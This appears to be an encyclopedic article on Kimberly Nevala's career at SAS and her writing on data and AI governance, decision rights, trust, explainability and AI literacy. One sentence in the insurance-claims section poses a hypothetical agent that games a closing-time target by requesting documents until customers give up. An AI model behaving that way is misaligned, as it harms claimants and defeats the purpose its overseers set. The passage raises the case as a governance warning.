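# Kimberly Nevala, SAS strategic advisor and host of the Pondering AI podcast

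## Who is Kimberly Nevala, and how did she come to work on AI?

Kimberly Nevala is a strategic advisor at the American software company SAS, where she counsels businesses on what they can and cannot expect from data analysis and artificial intelligence. She has written a column on governance for the trade magazine *Big Data Quarterly* since 2019 and hosts *Pondering AI*, an interview podcast with transcripts. These document her opinions in some detail, but the public facts about her career come almost entirely from short biographies published by SAS, magazines and conference organisers, which give job titles without starting dates.

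SAS sells software for managing and analysing data, along with related services. It grew out of an agricultural research project at North Carolina State University fifty years ago, according to a company press release (SAS, 2026). On the web page for *The Machine Learning Primer*, one of Nevala's e-books, SAS reported having customers at more than 83,000 sites and described its business as analytics, data management and business intelligence, meaning reports and dashboards that show managers how a business is doing. By 2025, it was calling itself a global leader in "data and AI" in *Study*, a press release about trust in AI. Nevala's job descriptions changed in much the same direction.

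Her subject throughout has been governance, which one of her stories helps explain. In a December 2024 column, archived on DBTA's *Kimberly Nevala* page, she recalled sitting in an aircraft at the gate for close to two hours while the airline's app reported an on-time departure. When she asked the crew about this, she learned that the airline counted a closed door as a departure, so the report was correct by its definition but useless to the passengers.

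Data governance is the set of rules, roles and habits by which an organisation decides how to define, use and protect its data. At the airline, it would determine what "departed" means and who needs to know when the meaning changes. Decision rights specify who may make which decisions. For example, the operations department might decide what counts as a departure, while customer service decides what the app shows. AI governance determines who decides whether, where and how the organisation builds and uses AI systems, and who is responsible for the results. Suppose the airline trained a system on its departure records to predict missed connections and rebook passengers. Someone would have to decide whether the system may rebook people without asking them, and someone would have to answer to a family if it sent them to the wrong city. The system would also have learned from records that list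 a plane as leaving on time even though it sat at the gate for two hours, which is one reason a specialist in data governance has something to offer on AI.

### Baseline Consulting and SAS

Nevala's earliest recorded job was as principal consultant at Baseline Consulting, a firm that specialised in business and data strategy. A-Team Insight's *DataFlux Acquires Baseline Consulting* lists its work as including data quality, data governance, data warehousing (gathering a company's records into one store for analysis) and master data management. Master data management means keeping a single agreed record of each customer, product or supplier, so that departments do not work from conflicting ones. Baseline was particularly strong in financial services, retail, healthcare and communications.

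DataFlux, which DecisionStats' *Jill Dyche on 2012* describes as part of SAS, bought Baseline in 2011. Baseline's co-founder Jill Dyché went with it and became vice president of the SAS Best Practices team, according to TDWI's *Contributor*. Nevala was on the same team, so she may well have joined SAS the same way, but no published note confirms this or dates her move.

Nevala was at SAS by the end of 2013, when she signed an article on decision rights for the data-management training organisation TDWI as a director on the Best Practices team (Nevala, 2013). DataWeek's *Kimberly Nevala* (2014), a speaker's note for a conference that September, lists her duties as industry education, strategies for key clients, and market analysis, in the fields of business intelligence and analytics, data governance and master data management. It also credits her with over 15 years of advising clients, which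 would mean she started no later than 1999. That figure is best treated as approximate, because an undated SAS note repeats the phrase almost word for word. KMWorld's *Kimberly Nevala*, an early author's note, also mentions workshops for clients.

In her years as a director, she wrote practically and was rather impatient with ceremony. In the 2013 article she argued that companies that make decisions about their data case by case make them capriciously, and that clear rules for acquiring, using and sharing data make a business faster as well as safer. *Data Governance as Usual*, her undated KMWorld article for managers whose first governance project has succeeded, explains how such rules should work. She wrote that a programme is complete when it has the minimum capabilities needed to do the job, and that managers should use the standard frameworks as references, not blueprints. In her view,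 people can skip meetings about issues that don't affect them and over which they hold no decision rights. She also recommended that staff make routine decisions about data, within stated limits, as close as possible to where they create and maintain it, and pass only the exceptions up to data stewards (the people responsible for particular data), councils or executives.

She also questioned whether the rules worked. *Information Governance in Principle or Practice?*, an undated post that followed a talk at a data governance conference, describes an online purchase for which the seller demanded a supposedly more secure identity check. Nevala did not want to hand over a government ID, so she chose the alternative, an account with a third party, and set up a new email account to register. Three minutes later the service had verified her identity. The check had failed at its purpose, although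 buyer and seller both got the sale they wanted. She concluded that organisations which mistake the appearance of control for compliance would struggle most as data and ways of working changed. This is a single anecdote about one website, but her question, whether a practice that is sound in principle does anything in practice, also applies to the AI policies she later wrote about.

Nevala's title changed to strategic advisor sometime between September 2014 and September 2018. The earliest dated note to use the new title accompanies a talk at the Strata data conference in New York on 12 September 2018. DBTA's *Kimberly Nevala* (2019), a speaker's note for the Data Summit conference, says she advises customers on analytics, data governance, "analytic culture" and change management, with a current focus on the business potential and practical limits of AI and machine learning. SAS has since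 added other titles. *Kimberly Nevala*, on the SAS blog, lists her job title as "Advisory Business Solutions Manager" but still describes her as a strategic advisor. SAS's *Thought-provoking AI conversations for informed technology leaders*, a page promoting its podcasts, also calls her a "global content advisor" and states that presenters' opinions are their own and not the company's.

### The e-books on machine learning and AI

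The 2014 description of Nevala's job doesn't mention AI, but in 2018 it was the main thing she spoke about. The e-books she wrote for SAS roughly trace this change. Her earlier titles include *Sustainable Data Governance* and *Anatomy of an Analytic Enterprise*. She then wrote *The Machine Learning Primer*, *Making Sense of AI* and *Rationalizing Risk in AI*.

SAS's *The Machine Learning Primer* (2019) introduced business readers to machine learning, the branch of AI in which software derives its rules from examples in data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. It surveyed problems that suit machine learning, described four types, and offered ten best practices and a checklist for getting ready. TDWI's site listed the e-book in April 2019, but it is probably older, since Nevala was still a director when she wrote an article to promote it. The summary of TDWI's *Making Sense of AI*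 (2019), listed that January, is mostly about cooperation between people and machines and how to deploy smart systems in ways that people find natural.

Nevala's promotional article, *Machine learning for beginners and beyond*, gives ten pieces of advice, all of which she called nontechnical. Some are about persuasion, such as teaching executives concepts rather than theorems and using analogies before engineering diagrams. She also wrote that a weaker model with more data will often beat a complicated model with less, even when the larger data set is dirtier, so a team has to weigh each gain in predictive power against the loss in ease of use and in how well people can interpret the result. Models also need to be refreshed with new data because their success can change the patterns they learned from, as when a retailer uses one to persuade customers to buy differently.

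The article also covers governance, though she did not call it that. She insisted that people other than the data scientist must settle what the system should predict, whether the results match expectations, and what happens if nobody deals with the exceptions. Her eighth tip, on risks "real and perceived", covers ethics. There she quoted John Foreman, then chief data scientist at the email company MailChimp, who had warned of "laser-guided disingenuous arguments" in marketing once companies can predict what an individual will do. She wanted companies to deal with privacy at the outset. At the end of the tip she stressed a commercial reason, that customers and employees will not fully adopt a system they do not trust.

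The e-book *Rationalizing Risk in AI* addresses that worry about adoption. According to SAS's summary of the same name, its thesis is that a company cannot avoid risk entirely but can reason about it, and that a company waiting for perfect AI will miss what present AI offers. In her Strata talk, *Rationalizing risk in AI and ML*, Nevala (2018) attributed the problem to an expectation that AI should be infallible. She argued that this expectation, combined with inexperience, ethical concerns and public exposure, can derail a programme before it has properly started.

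To deal with this problem, Nevala proposed three questions in another, undated presentation, described in O'Reilly's *How to become a truly data driven organization*. AI systems are probabilistic, she said, so they will sometimes get two plus two wrong. A company should therefore ask what specific errors a system could make and what concrete outcomes would follow, what bias will affect people's willingness to use the system, and how much risk the company is prepared to tolerate. In the airline's case, the first question distinguishes a needless rebooking from a stranded passenger. The second might reveal that gate staff override every suggestion because they distrust machines, or that they override none. The third would determine whether the system acts alone or only makes suggestions.

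This is sensible, and more useful than demanding zero errors, which no human process achieves either, but two reservations seem fair. SAS sells analytics and AI software, so it gains when customers stop waiting. The third question also concerns the organisation's tolerance for risk, but the person harmed by a mistake is often a customer who had no say in it. Nevala did discuss customers in the same presentation, but mainly as people who would need to accept mistakes and let the company fix them.

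Nevala presented much of this material in talks. Her Strata session, which came between appearances at DataWeek in 2014 and Data Summit in 2019, was a non-technical one for executives, programme managers and practising data scientists. A SAS photograph shows her speaking at SAS Innovate, the company's own conference, in 2024.

### The column, and the turn to ethics

The earliest column in her archive, "Opportunity and Threat: The Intersection of AI and Data Governance", is dated 23 December 2019. By 17 September 2026 the archive held 28 pieces, and she has written three to five in each full year. Her three columns from 2020 moved away from AI to cover opening up data to everyone in a company, the risks of unfamiliar data sources, and the sudden prominence of charts in public life.

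Nevala turned to ethics in January 2021, in a column arguing that it will take root only if an organisation builds governance into the way it handles AI. In May she returned to the subject of the risk e-book and asked when, under what conditions and how often a system is likely to err. In September she told companies to ask "Why not?" before they build something, and one of her reasons for holding back was that an application might fail to safeguard "human dignity and liberties". A year later she wrote about the gap in knowledge between those who sell AI systems and the people the systems are used on, often without their knowledge. These columns give much more weight to people outside the company than the three questions about risk did. She also kept writing about her older subjects, data sharing and the mechanics of governance, and the columns on ethics mostly treat it as something that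 governance has to carry out.

Nevala began her podcast with the same concern, announcing a season on "the imperative for responsible AI" in the first episode, Pondering AI's *Power and Peril of AI with Michael Kanaan*. No interview has come to light in which Nevala, as the guest, explains why she turned to ethics. But she did briefly recall her early work in Pondering AI's *Keeping Science in Data Science with Patrick Hall*, telling Hall, a data scientist and former SAS colleague, that the two of them had done a lot of work "in the early days" helping people understand the basics of AI and machine learning. That fits the *Primer* and its companions, and it explains how she came to AI, but not why she chose the subjects she wrote about afterwards.

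Since then the column has covered new kinds of AI as they appeared. Generative AI produces text, images or other content, and includes the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In February 2023 Nevala joked that discussions about ChatGPT had inspired her column but that ChatGPT had not written it. In January 2024 she devoted a column to generative AI, comparing its arrival in corporate life to "confetti from a carnival cannon". Her November 2025 column was about agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks of several steps and act through other software, with some freedom to choose the steps. She described them as exercises in automating complex workflows, good for finding weaknesses in a company's existing governance.

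## How does she say organisations should govern AI?

Nevala's main claim about governance is that its purpose is to guide the decisions people make, and that its subject is not data or AI. In an October 2025 column for DBTA, *Governance Is for People, Not Machines*, she wrote that data and AI systems are inanimate objects, however humanlike a chatbot may seem, and that people decide whether, why, when and where to use them. She thought this was true of agentic systems as well. On this view, when an insurer lets software refuse claims, people have still chosen to use it that way and set its limits, and governance deals with those choices and their effects on claimants.

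Nevala thinks much of what companies call governance is only a set of tools for it, such as policy documents, monitoring software and RACI matrices, which are charts showing who is responsible and accountable for each task and whom to consult or inform. In her view, governance happens in the daily decisions of employees at every level: which problems a team tries to solve, which technology it uses, what actions it allows, and when it stops. A company could have an excellent AI policy and still govern badly if the team buying a hiring tool never thinks about it.

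Michigan Ross' *Executive Education Insights* is milder about the charts. It says that frameworks such as RACI often fall short because teams apply them incorrectly, which suggests that a competent team could make them work. Nevala would not count even a correct chart as governance. The practical difference is small, though, because she too wants an organisation to settle who decides what.

She was harsher about "feature-led governance", which means letting a product's capabilities determine what the company allows. She objected that this hands decisions to the firms that sell the software. Unless a company runs everything on one application, it also takes on a different ethical stance and level of risk with each product. Suppose an insurer buys a chatbot that keeps customers' conversations for a year, a fraud detector that deletes its data after a month, and a claims system that makes payments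 without review by default. The insurer now has two retention periods and a policy on reviewing payments, though nobody there decided on any of them.

Nevala wanted companies to pay attention to new features. A new capability can raise a question nobody had considered, or remove the reason for an earlier refusal. But she thought an organisation's values and red lines should mostly stay the same, and that an organisation without clear expectations to judge new features against has no governance.

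### Who decides what

Nevala said in DBTA's *Appropriate Reliance* (July 2025) that the hardest part of governance is working out which people make which decisions. To address this, she borrowed the idea of appropriate reliance from AI literacy, where it usually means that a user can tell when a model's output is accurate or applicable, and applied it to colleagues. For example, a claims handler relies appropriately on her manager if she settles the claims she understands and passes on those that need the manager's knowledge or authority.

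When decision rights are too tight, the people doing the work have no control over it and the business becomes slow and top-heavy. Nevala thought these workers were more likely to quietly work around the rules, or to play down problems if they raised them at all. This is probably worse than slowness, because managers can't see it. When decision rights are too loose, teams put short-term fixes ahead of long-term value and duplicate each other's work, and risk rises.

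To find the right balance, she would ask each group of staff which decisions they believe they should be able to make, which they shouldn't make and why, and which they have to make now but aren't comfortable making. For each answer, she would also ask how having or lacking the authority affects their work. The question about discomfort seems especially useful, because an organisation chart won't show that someone has authority she would rather not have. A junior handler might be approving water-damage claims she can't assess because her supervisor left and nobody replaced him.

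Nevala wanted companies to record their existing arrangement for making decisions and also find out why people do or don't make them with confidence. The person assigned a decision may lack the authority or expertise for it, or may be the right person but need better guidance. The next questions are who should make the decision, why, and what other information would help them make it confidently.

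She also proposed examining escalations, the issues that staff refer to someone more senior. A company should ask how often they happen, what they are for, whether they serve or protect a business need, what percentage have similar causes, and whether guidance or standards could eliminate them. In an invented example, an insurer's staff escalate 40 claims a week, and 30 of them are about whether a policy covers a phone dropped by the customer's child. A paragraph of guidance would eliminate those 30. The other ten might involve suspected fraud, in which case staff should continue to escalate them.

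Nevala wants to spread decisions widely by giving different ones to different people, and her question about who should make a decision calls for a definite answer. Responsibility can be lost when many people share one decision. Stanford Law School's *A Paralysis Prescription* (2026) describes an organisation with so many oversight bodies that tracing responsibility becomes "an exercise in finger-pointing", because members of each committee assume that others have done the rigorous review. Nevala did not explain how to proceed when two groups claim the same decision, or when neither wants it. Both situations seem likely once a company starts asking its staff what they think they should decide, and someone will need the authority to settle them.

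### Six things to know about a decision

In DBTA's *Back to Basics* in May 2026, Nevala observed that designers traditionally consider the outcomes of an AI or analytics system as a whole. As these systems become more common and more connected, she thought designers should profile each decision point in the process on six factors, well before they design the model.

| Factor | What the organisation should establish |
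|---|---|
| Complexion | Whether the output informs a decision, influences it or determines it |
| Error tolerance | How accurate the results must be, given the law, company policy, appetite for risk and customers' expectations |
| Knock-on effects | What comes before and after the decision, and what an error would set off |
| Ability to adopt | What the recipient needs to know, and which incentives or psychological factors affect how they use the output |
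| Data coverage | Which cases and populations the data represents |
| Input reliability | Whether the inputs are stable or volatile, and how much change the system can absorb |

Nevala treated complexion as the foundation for the other five factors, and complained that companies often overlook it or take it for granted. Complexion is also changing quickly in some industries. SAS's press release *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) described banks moving quickly towards having AI make important credit, treasury and risk decisions autonomously, where before it only informed them. In Nevala's terms, those decisions would move from informative to determinative. A bank that made this change without revisiting the other five factors would rely on an error tolerance it had chosen for a different kind of decision.

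### A thousand insurance claims

Nevala had already described a case that fits these factors in November 2025, in DBTA's *Agentic AI Runs the Governance Gauntlet*. Drawing on a podcast conversation with Maximilian Vogel, she argued that agentic AI need not replace an entire business process. An insurer would do better to target the 80% of claims in well-bounded categories, typically lower-value incidents involving a single event or item. The system could process most of these from start to finish.

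Out of 1,000 claims, then, 800 would go to the agent and 200 straight to people. Nevala gave no figure for the majority, but if the agent completed 600 and passed the other 200 to a person partway through, people would handle 400 claims in total. Every number here except the 80% is illustrative, as is the use of her six factors, which she published six months later.

Data coverage helps decide which claims belong among the 800. If the insurer only began covering electric bicycles last year, it should probably leave claims for stolen ones to people for now, even though each involves a single item of modest value, because it has few past claims to learn from. Input reliability matters once the claims have been chosen. After a hailstorm, windscreen claims might multiply while garages raise their prices, and an agent that had learned normal repair costs could start rejecting honest invoices as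 inflated. The insurer might therefore send all windscreen claims to people whenever the average invoice rises beyond a set amount.

The agent's output can also play different roles within the same process. It is determinative for the 600 claims the agent completes. For the 200 it hands over, the output is influential if the agent recommends a payment, and only informative if it summarises the file. Nevala described a similar arrangement in which the agent processes, prioritises and packages information up to a defined point, where a human expert takes over. The insurer could use this arrangement for the 200 claims it never meant the agent to decide.

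Suppose the agent gets 18 of its 600 claims wrong, an error rate of 3%. If it overpays 18 customers by $50 each, the insurer loses $900, which may not matter much to it. If it wrongly refuses 18 claims, 18 people go without money the insurer owes them, and the regulator may get involved. The error rate is the same in both cases, so the insurer can't judge from accuracy alone whether the system is good enough.

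Nevala's advice on risk tolerance has improved. In the earlier presentation that O'Reilly summarised, she asked about the organisation's own tolerance. By 2026 she also wanted companies to consider what users and customers expect, warning that both groups quickly lose trust when their expectations differ from the company's. This partly protects the people a mistake would harm, although the company still judges what its customers would tolerate.

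Knock-on effects are easy to underestimate. Suppose a simple claim takes a handler 20 minutes and a difficult one takes 90. Before the insurer introduced the agent, the 600 simple claims took 200 hours and the 400 difficult ones took 600 hours. The agent has removed 60% of the claims but only 25% of the work. A manager who cut the claims team by 60% would soon have a large backlog, even though the agent was working as planned. Nevala's warning about "widgets that work while systems fail" would apply here.

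The ability to adopt also matters. A handler who receives a half-finished claim needs to know what the agent checked and why it stopped. If the insurer pays her by the number of claims she closes, she will be tempted to accept whatever the agent recommends. But *SAS launches AI Navigator for enterprise governance* (Lagonsin, 2026) cites research by SAS and the market-research firm IDC which found that employees often override AI recommendations when they can't understand or explain how the system reached them. Either habit could make the final decisions less accurate than the insurer expected from testing the agent alone.

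Nevala insisted that people must set the boundaries for an AI agent, rather than expect the agent or a language model to work them out as it goes along. They have to decide when the agent must pass a case to a person, when a person may delegate one to the agent, and whether the agent works alongside the human process or forms part of it. She also wanted limits on the agent's data and tools, repeated checks, and ways to correct it when it goes off course, which she considered inevitable. She didn't expect a quick proof of concept to grow naturally into a reliable product.

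A system can also fail while appearing to succeed. Nevala borrowed Keren Katz's phrase "success in the wrong context" for an agent that works, but not as people expected. For instance, if the insurer told its agent to close claims quickly, the agent might achieve excellent closing times by requesting one document after another until customers gave up.

### What she has kept since 2021

Much of this advice predates the current interest in agents. In a May 2021 DBTA column, Nevala attributed errors partly to the data. She argued that no data set represents every possible past, present and future state, so even a perfectly prescient algorithm would err. The questions about data coverage and input reliability are more specific versions of the same idea.

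That September, in DBTA's *With AI and Data Solutions, Ask Why But Also*, she told the creators of AI systems to become their own worst critics. People naturally defend what they have made, she wrote, and AI systems amplify small errors and biases because they act at scale. She suggested looking for reasons why the application might be a bad idea, people might not use it as intended, the data might not represent what the company thinks it does, and the model might misread cause and effect. She meant this criticism to be constructive and to help creators see where to direct their efforts next.

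In DBTA's *Three Common Governance Mistakes* (February 2023), Nevala called decision rights "the crux of governance". She recalled a previous job rebooting governance programmes after the original consultants had left. The companies often had a thick binder of organisation charts and process flows that looked much like another client's with the names changed. She thought this copying rarely worked because people make important decisions through relationships that the charts don't show. She therefore argued that each company needs its own governance blueprint and should keep revising it as its people, strategies and technology change. This experience may explain why her 2025 method starts with asking staff what they actually decide.

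The six factors omit an important question from her 2021 list, which is whether the application is a good idea at all. In her 2026 column, she starts by assuming that the organisation has already identified the right problem. That is reasonable in a column about design, but an insurer could work through all six factors and still build an accurate, reliable system for predicting which customers will accept an unfairly low offer. Anyone using the newer list would benefit from going through the older one first.

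### Questions without thresholds

The method's main weakness is that Nevala provides questions without thresholds. She did not say what error rate is too high, how many escalations are too many, or how much of the population the data must cover before a company automates a decision. She also reported no measured results in these columns, such as a drop in errors at a company that had followed her advice. Her work on failed programmes gives her advice some support, but readers have only her brief recollection of that work.

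This is partly because she was writing short columns for practitioners and presented her questions about decision rights and agents as starting points. A universal threshold would also make little sense, because an error rate that is fine for cracked phone screens could be intolerable for disability claims. Fixed numbers might also encourage the sort of copying she had warned against in 2023.

Even so, she could have shown how a company might turn a question into a number. Suppose a human check costs the insurer $10 and catches every mistake, and each wrongful payment costs it $250. Checking every claim then saves money if the agent wrongly pays more than 4% of claims, because 4% of $250 is $10. But the same calculation fails for wrongful refusals. If the customer doesn't complain, the insurer keeps the $250, so a manager who counted only the insurer's costs would never pay for a check. The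 threshold therefore depends on how the company counts customers' losses as well as its own. Nevala is right to consider customers' expectations, but she did not say how much weight they should get.

Her employer also has a commercial interest in AI governance. In October 2026 SAS launched SAS AI Navigator, which Lagonsin described as a tool for listing a company's AI uses, models and agents, including those from other suppliers, and linking them to internal policies and outside regulations. New and existing SAS customers get it free for six months. When SAS announced the product that spring, it quoted Reggie Townsend, its vice president for AI ethics, governance and social impact, calling AI governance "a growth driver" for the companies that adopt it.

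SAS therefore stands to gain when executives accept Nevala's view that governance is necessary and difficult. Her point that each application carries its own level of risk could also be used to argue for buying one tool to track them all. But companies that took her advice seriously would expect more from their vendors, and her warning about handing decisions to solution providers applies to SAS as much as to its competitors. She did not promote a SAS product in any of these columns.

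Nevala's view that every blueprint should be unique gives particular reason to be wary of the tool's "policy packs", unless customers treat them as drafts. The packs come from partners including the consulting firm Protiviti, and contain ready-made compliance guidelines, risk classifications and sets of questions, so that customers need not write policies from scratch. As heise online's *SAS* pointed out, a general product cannot cover national differences, industry requirements or the interpretation of particular rules, and SAS refers customers to its partners for help.

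Early evidence about the tool mostly concerns its potential. Michel van Genderen, a doctor at Erasmus University Medical Centre in the Netherlands, which tested the tool, called it "a promising foundation" for bringing governance processes together. SAS advertises that customers will be able to see "who owns what" across their uses of AI. This could help an insurer find the person responsible for its claims agent, but someone would still have to ask that person why the agent is allowed to refuse a claim without review.

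## How far does she think people should rely on AI systems?

Nevala thinks people should rely on an AI system only as far as they have good reason to expect it to do the particular job they give it. She explained this most fully in a joint interview with Kristi Boyd, a specialist in trustworthy AI at SAS, which the company published on its blog in March 2026.

Nevala defined trust as the belief that someone or something will behave as expected, and trustworthiness as the extent to which they actually will. Her example was a clever nephew who swears he has brushed his teeth. The boy's uncle believes him, but Nevala believes only that the toothbrush has touched some toothpaste, and she decides how closely to supervise him on that basis.

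Her doubt is useful because it is specific. A hospital could treat software that writes up consultations in the same way, relying on it for the gist of a conversation but checking every drug dose. Asking the doctors whether they trust the software overall would miss this difference.

Boyd defined trustworthiness a little differently, as whether people develop and run a system in a way that facilitates trust. A carefully documented and tested system could meet her definition but fail Nevala's if it still made a lot of mistakes. Careful work usually makes a system more reliable, so the two definitions will often give the same result, but they give different results in the survey that SAS uses to support its views on trust.

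In a column for DBTA the same month, Nevala called governance the "connective tissue" between trust and trustworthiness. She probably meant that people can't judge how much to trust a system unless somebody has tested it, recorded where it fails and told them.

### Why fluent language misleads people

Nevala told SAS that words and confidence are seductive. People tend to mistake fluency for intelligence, and confident speakers and writers have always been persuasive. She called AI systems that generate language "confident confabulators". To confabulate is to fill a gap with a plausible invention, without meaning to deceive. A nervous employee who is guessing often sounds unsure, but a chatbot's wrong answers can read as smoothly as its right ones, so people lose that warning. Boyd added that people unconsciously treat a chatbot as they would treat another person, presuming it innocent until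 proven guilty.

Nevala said that much of this disorientation is "by design", and that different design choices could reduce it to an extent if regulation and training enforced them. Her call for regulation is notable because her columns mostly concern what a company can do for itself, but she did not say what the regulation should require. Boyd suggested asking how much people need AI systems to interact like humans, and whether the jokes are necessary.

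Showing people where an answer came from would probably help more than removing the jokes. A dry, official tone can be persuasive too, and a chatbot that gave the wrong refund policy like a legal notice might fool more customers than a chatty one. If the chatbot displayed the relevant paragraph of the policy next to its answer, customers could at least check the answer.

### What the survey's "200%" measures

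Lindsey Williams, the SAS marketing specialist who wrote up the interview, cited a survey result as evidence of the problem. She wrote that people trust generative AI more than traditional machine learning by a margin of 200%, and that this was a matter of literacy as well as trust. These remarks appear to be Williams's, not Nevala's.

The figure comes from SAS's *Data and AI Impact Report* (2025), for which IDC surveyed 2,375 IT professionals and business leaders worldwide. It is narrower than Williams's summary suggests, because it covers only respondents whose organisations scored low on SAS's Trustworthy AI Index. The report does not include the survey question about trust, but its glossary defines trust in AI as a subjective willingness to rely on it, which is close to Nevala's definition.

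The charts in the report show where the 200% comes from. Each figure below is a share of everyone surveyed.

| Organisation's score on the index | High trust in generative AI | High trust in machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Low (80% of respondents) | 36% | 12% |
| High (20% of respondents) | 8% | 2% |

In the low-scoring group, three times as many respondents had high trust in generative AI as in machine learning. In the high-scoring group it was four times as many, although rounding makes that ratio very approximate. Organisations with good safeguards therefore seem to prefer generative AI at least as strongly as those without them. Among all respondents, 48% reported "complete trust" in generative AI, 33% in agentic AI and 18% in traditional AI, according to SAS's press release.

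A more serious difficulty is that the index measures how far an organisation has adopted practices such as data governance, explainability and risk management, not how often its AI systems are right. Adopting these practices is roughly what Boyd means by trustworthiness, but Nevala's definition concerns how the system will behave. A company with a low score might have bought an excellent chatbot that its staff are right to rely on.

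The survey does support Nevala in a way that SAS did not point out. For AI as a whole, 44% of respondents had high trust and 20% worked for organisations that scored high on the index. If trust had nothing to do with an organisation's practices, about 9% of respondents (44% of that 20%) would be in both groups. SAS found 9%, and the other three combinations of trust and score also match the expected figures to the nearest percentage point. So a manager's trust in AI is almost no guide to whether the organisation has done the work that might justify it.

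SAS attributed the preference for generative AI to a "humanlike bias", meaning that people trust systems that feel intuitive and conversational. That fits what Nevala said about fluency, but the survey can't establish it because IDC didn't compare a conversational system with a plainer one that did the same job. Familiarity could also explain the result, since a manager who uses a chatbot every day may never have seen the fraud model her company runs in the background. Respondents may also have had different tasks in mind, and it takes less confidence to let a chatbot draft an email than to let a model approve a mortgage.

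It is also unclear what respondents meant by complete trust. In the same survey, 62% expressed concern about data privacy. If both percentages cover everyone surveyed, at least a tenth of respondents trusted generative AI completely and also had this concern.

### An accurate explanation of a bad decision

Explainability means being able to show how an AI system arrived at an output. Nevala told SAS that the biggest misconception about it is that a model with explainable output must be correct or fit for its purpose. An explanation can't show whether the factors behind a decision are practically or morally appropriate. People have to judge that, and she wanted them to use explanations as one input to their decisions and designs, never as the justification.

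Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan and the explanation is that applicants from that postcode have often defaulted. Even if the explanation is accurate, the applicant may have a secure job and no debts, and the bank may be penalising her for her neighbours' defaults. The explanation lets a loan officer notice this and object.

Nevala's argument also weakens SAS's reading of its own survey, which found that people trust generative AI more than machine learning. SAS considered this a paradox, partly because machine learning is "mathematically explainable". By her reasoning, an explainable model is easier to examine but can still be wrong.

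Employees still seem to care a great deal about explanations. *Trustworthy practices boost companies' ROI in AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 97.2% of users in the survey's second edition said they override AI recommendations in at least some cases. The most common reason worldwide was a missing explanation, whether or not the employee thought the output was correct. In South Africa, it was the system's lack of context. In the 2026 survey, trust was 76% for generative AI and 66% for agentic AI. Both figures are well above the previous year's, but the earlier ones counted only "complete" trust, so the difference may not reflect a real increase.

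SAS treats overriding mainly as a problem. If the aim is appropriate reliance, it makes sense to ask first which recommendations people override. Suppose a bank's system makes 100 recommendations and 90 are right. One loan officer overrides eight of the wrong recommendations and two of the right ones, which leaves the bank with four bad decisions. Her colleague overrides one wrong recommendation and nine right ones, which leaves it with 18, more than the ten it would have had if he had accepted everything. Both officers have an override rate of 10%, so the bank can't tell from the rate alone whose judgement to rely on.

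SAS reported that banks moving towards autonomous decisions expect to do so even if they can't explain those decisions. Nevala would not accept an explanation as sufficient grounds for letting a system decide autonomously, but a bank without one loses one way to find out whether its model is judging people by their postcodes.

### AI literacy, and why it is not enough

Nevala told SAS that AI literacy means understanding how an AI system works well enough to make a reasoned judgement about whether, when and how to use it in a given context. Boyd set a lower bar, comparing AI with electricity, which she knows well enough to change a light bulb safely, though nobody would hire her as an electrician. Unlike Boyd's standard, Nevala's definition includes being able to decide against using a system altogether. A teacher who knows how to write good prompts and protect pupils' data would be literate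 by Boyd's standard, but to meet Nevala's she would also need to be able to judge whether a chatbot should be marking essays at all.

Nevala said that this understanding must go beyond the surface. That is a lot to ask, because even the developers of a large language model often can't explain why it produced one sentence rather than another. The definition makes more sense if it requires practical knowledge, such as what the system learned from, which tasks it has failed at and what its errors tend to look like. She allowed for different levels and types of literacy, as there are with reading, so a teacher needn't know everything a developer knows.

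Ignorance about AI can also harm people who never chose to use it. According to DBTA's archive, Nevala argued in a September 2022 column that public misperceptions can enable companies to deploy invasive or unsound AI applications, even when nobody intends this. For instance, if people believe that software can read a job applicant's honesty from her face, an employer will find it easier to buy software sold on that false claim.

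Still, the myth about AI literacy that Nevala most wanted to retire was that it is all anyone needs. She compared it to phonics, which is a step towards reading but does not guarantee comprehension. The comparison slightly overstates what literacy can do, because it suggests that people lack only further understanding, when some lack the power to act on what they know. A nurse may understand that a triage system underrates chest pain in women but have no authority to ignore it and no time to argue. A job applicant may know that face-reading software is nonsense but accept it because she needs the job. Nevala's work on decision rights covers the nurse's problem better than her remarks on literacy do.

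For everyday use, Nevala advised healthy scepticism, first about whether generative AI is the right tool and then about how far to rely on its output. Boyd advised reading the output and doing a second draft before sending it to anyone.

### What people call AI

Nevala thinks careless language makes AI harder to govern. In her April 2024 column for DBTA, she discussed how the words people use to describe AI systems affect their ability to govern them effectively. She set aside whether chatbots understand anything and whether they are a step towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. That June she wrote that speaking of "the AI" is always a bad idea, and in October she objected to describing generative AI as an analytic Swiss Army knife, an analogy she considered actively harmful.

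She might worry about how companies describe AI and decide where to use it. A letter that says "the AI declined your application" gives the applicant nobody to complain to, whereas "we declined your application using a credit model" makes clear who is responsible. The term "AI" also lumps together chatbots, credit models and spam filters, which fail in different ways. And a company that thinks of generative AI as a Swiss Army knife may not check whether it suits the job.

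Describing a system in human terms is sometimes the quickest way to predict what it will do. A chess player who thinks "it wants my queen" will defend better than one who tries to follow the program's calculations. The description becomes misleading when someone infers more from it, such as that the program will regret taking the queen.

In September 2026 Nevala considered whether AI is a tool, an environment or a new form of intelligence. She thought these ideas made good dinner conversation, but that none of them clarified the work an organisation must do to deploy and manage AI systems confidently. That seems right for most purposes. A hospital, for example, has to test its triage system on women with chest pain whether it considers the system a tool or a new form of intelligence.

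### Who is responsible, and what agents can do

The way people describe AI systems affects how much autonomy they expect those systems to have. In her October 2025 column for DBTA, Nevala wrote that amid debates about "aligning or endowing such systems with values and self-directed objectives", it is critical to remember that the systems are inanimate and that people decide how to use them. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Nevala seems concerned that talk of a system's values distracts from the values of the people who deploy it.

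This is strong as a claim about responsibility. The people who deploy a credit model remain responsible for it however capable it becomes, since nobody can dismiss the model or make it pay compensation. In September 2026 SAS took much the same position, calling for governance that keeps people responsible for setting goals, defining guardrails and making high-risk decisions. Naming the responsible person arguably becomes more important as AI agents do more on their own, because fewer people will be watching when something goes wrong.

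Her description of agents as automated workflows, a claim about what they can do, has aged less well. In her November 2025 column for DBTA, she wrote that people must deliberately design every step, then immediately corrected "designed" to "constrained". When a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a fault, the agent may search the files, try a change, run the tests and try something else if they fail. The programmer sets the goal and decides which files the agent can alter, but nobody designs the sequence of steps. People can constrain such an agent, so her corrected claim holds, but "workflow automation" is a poor description of it.

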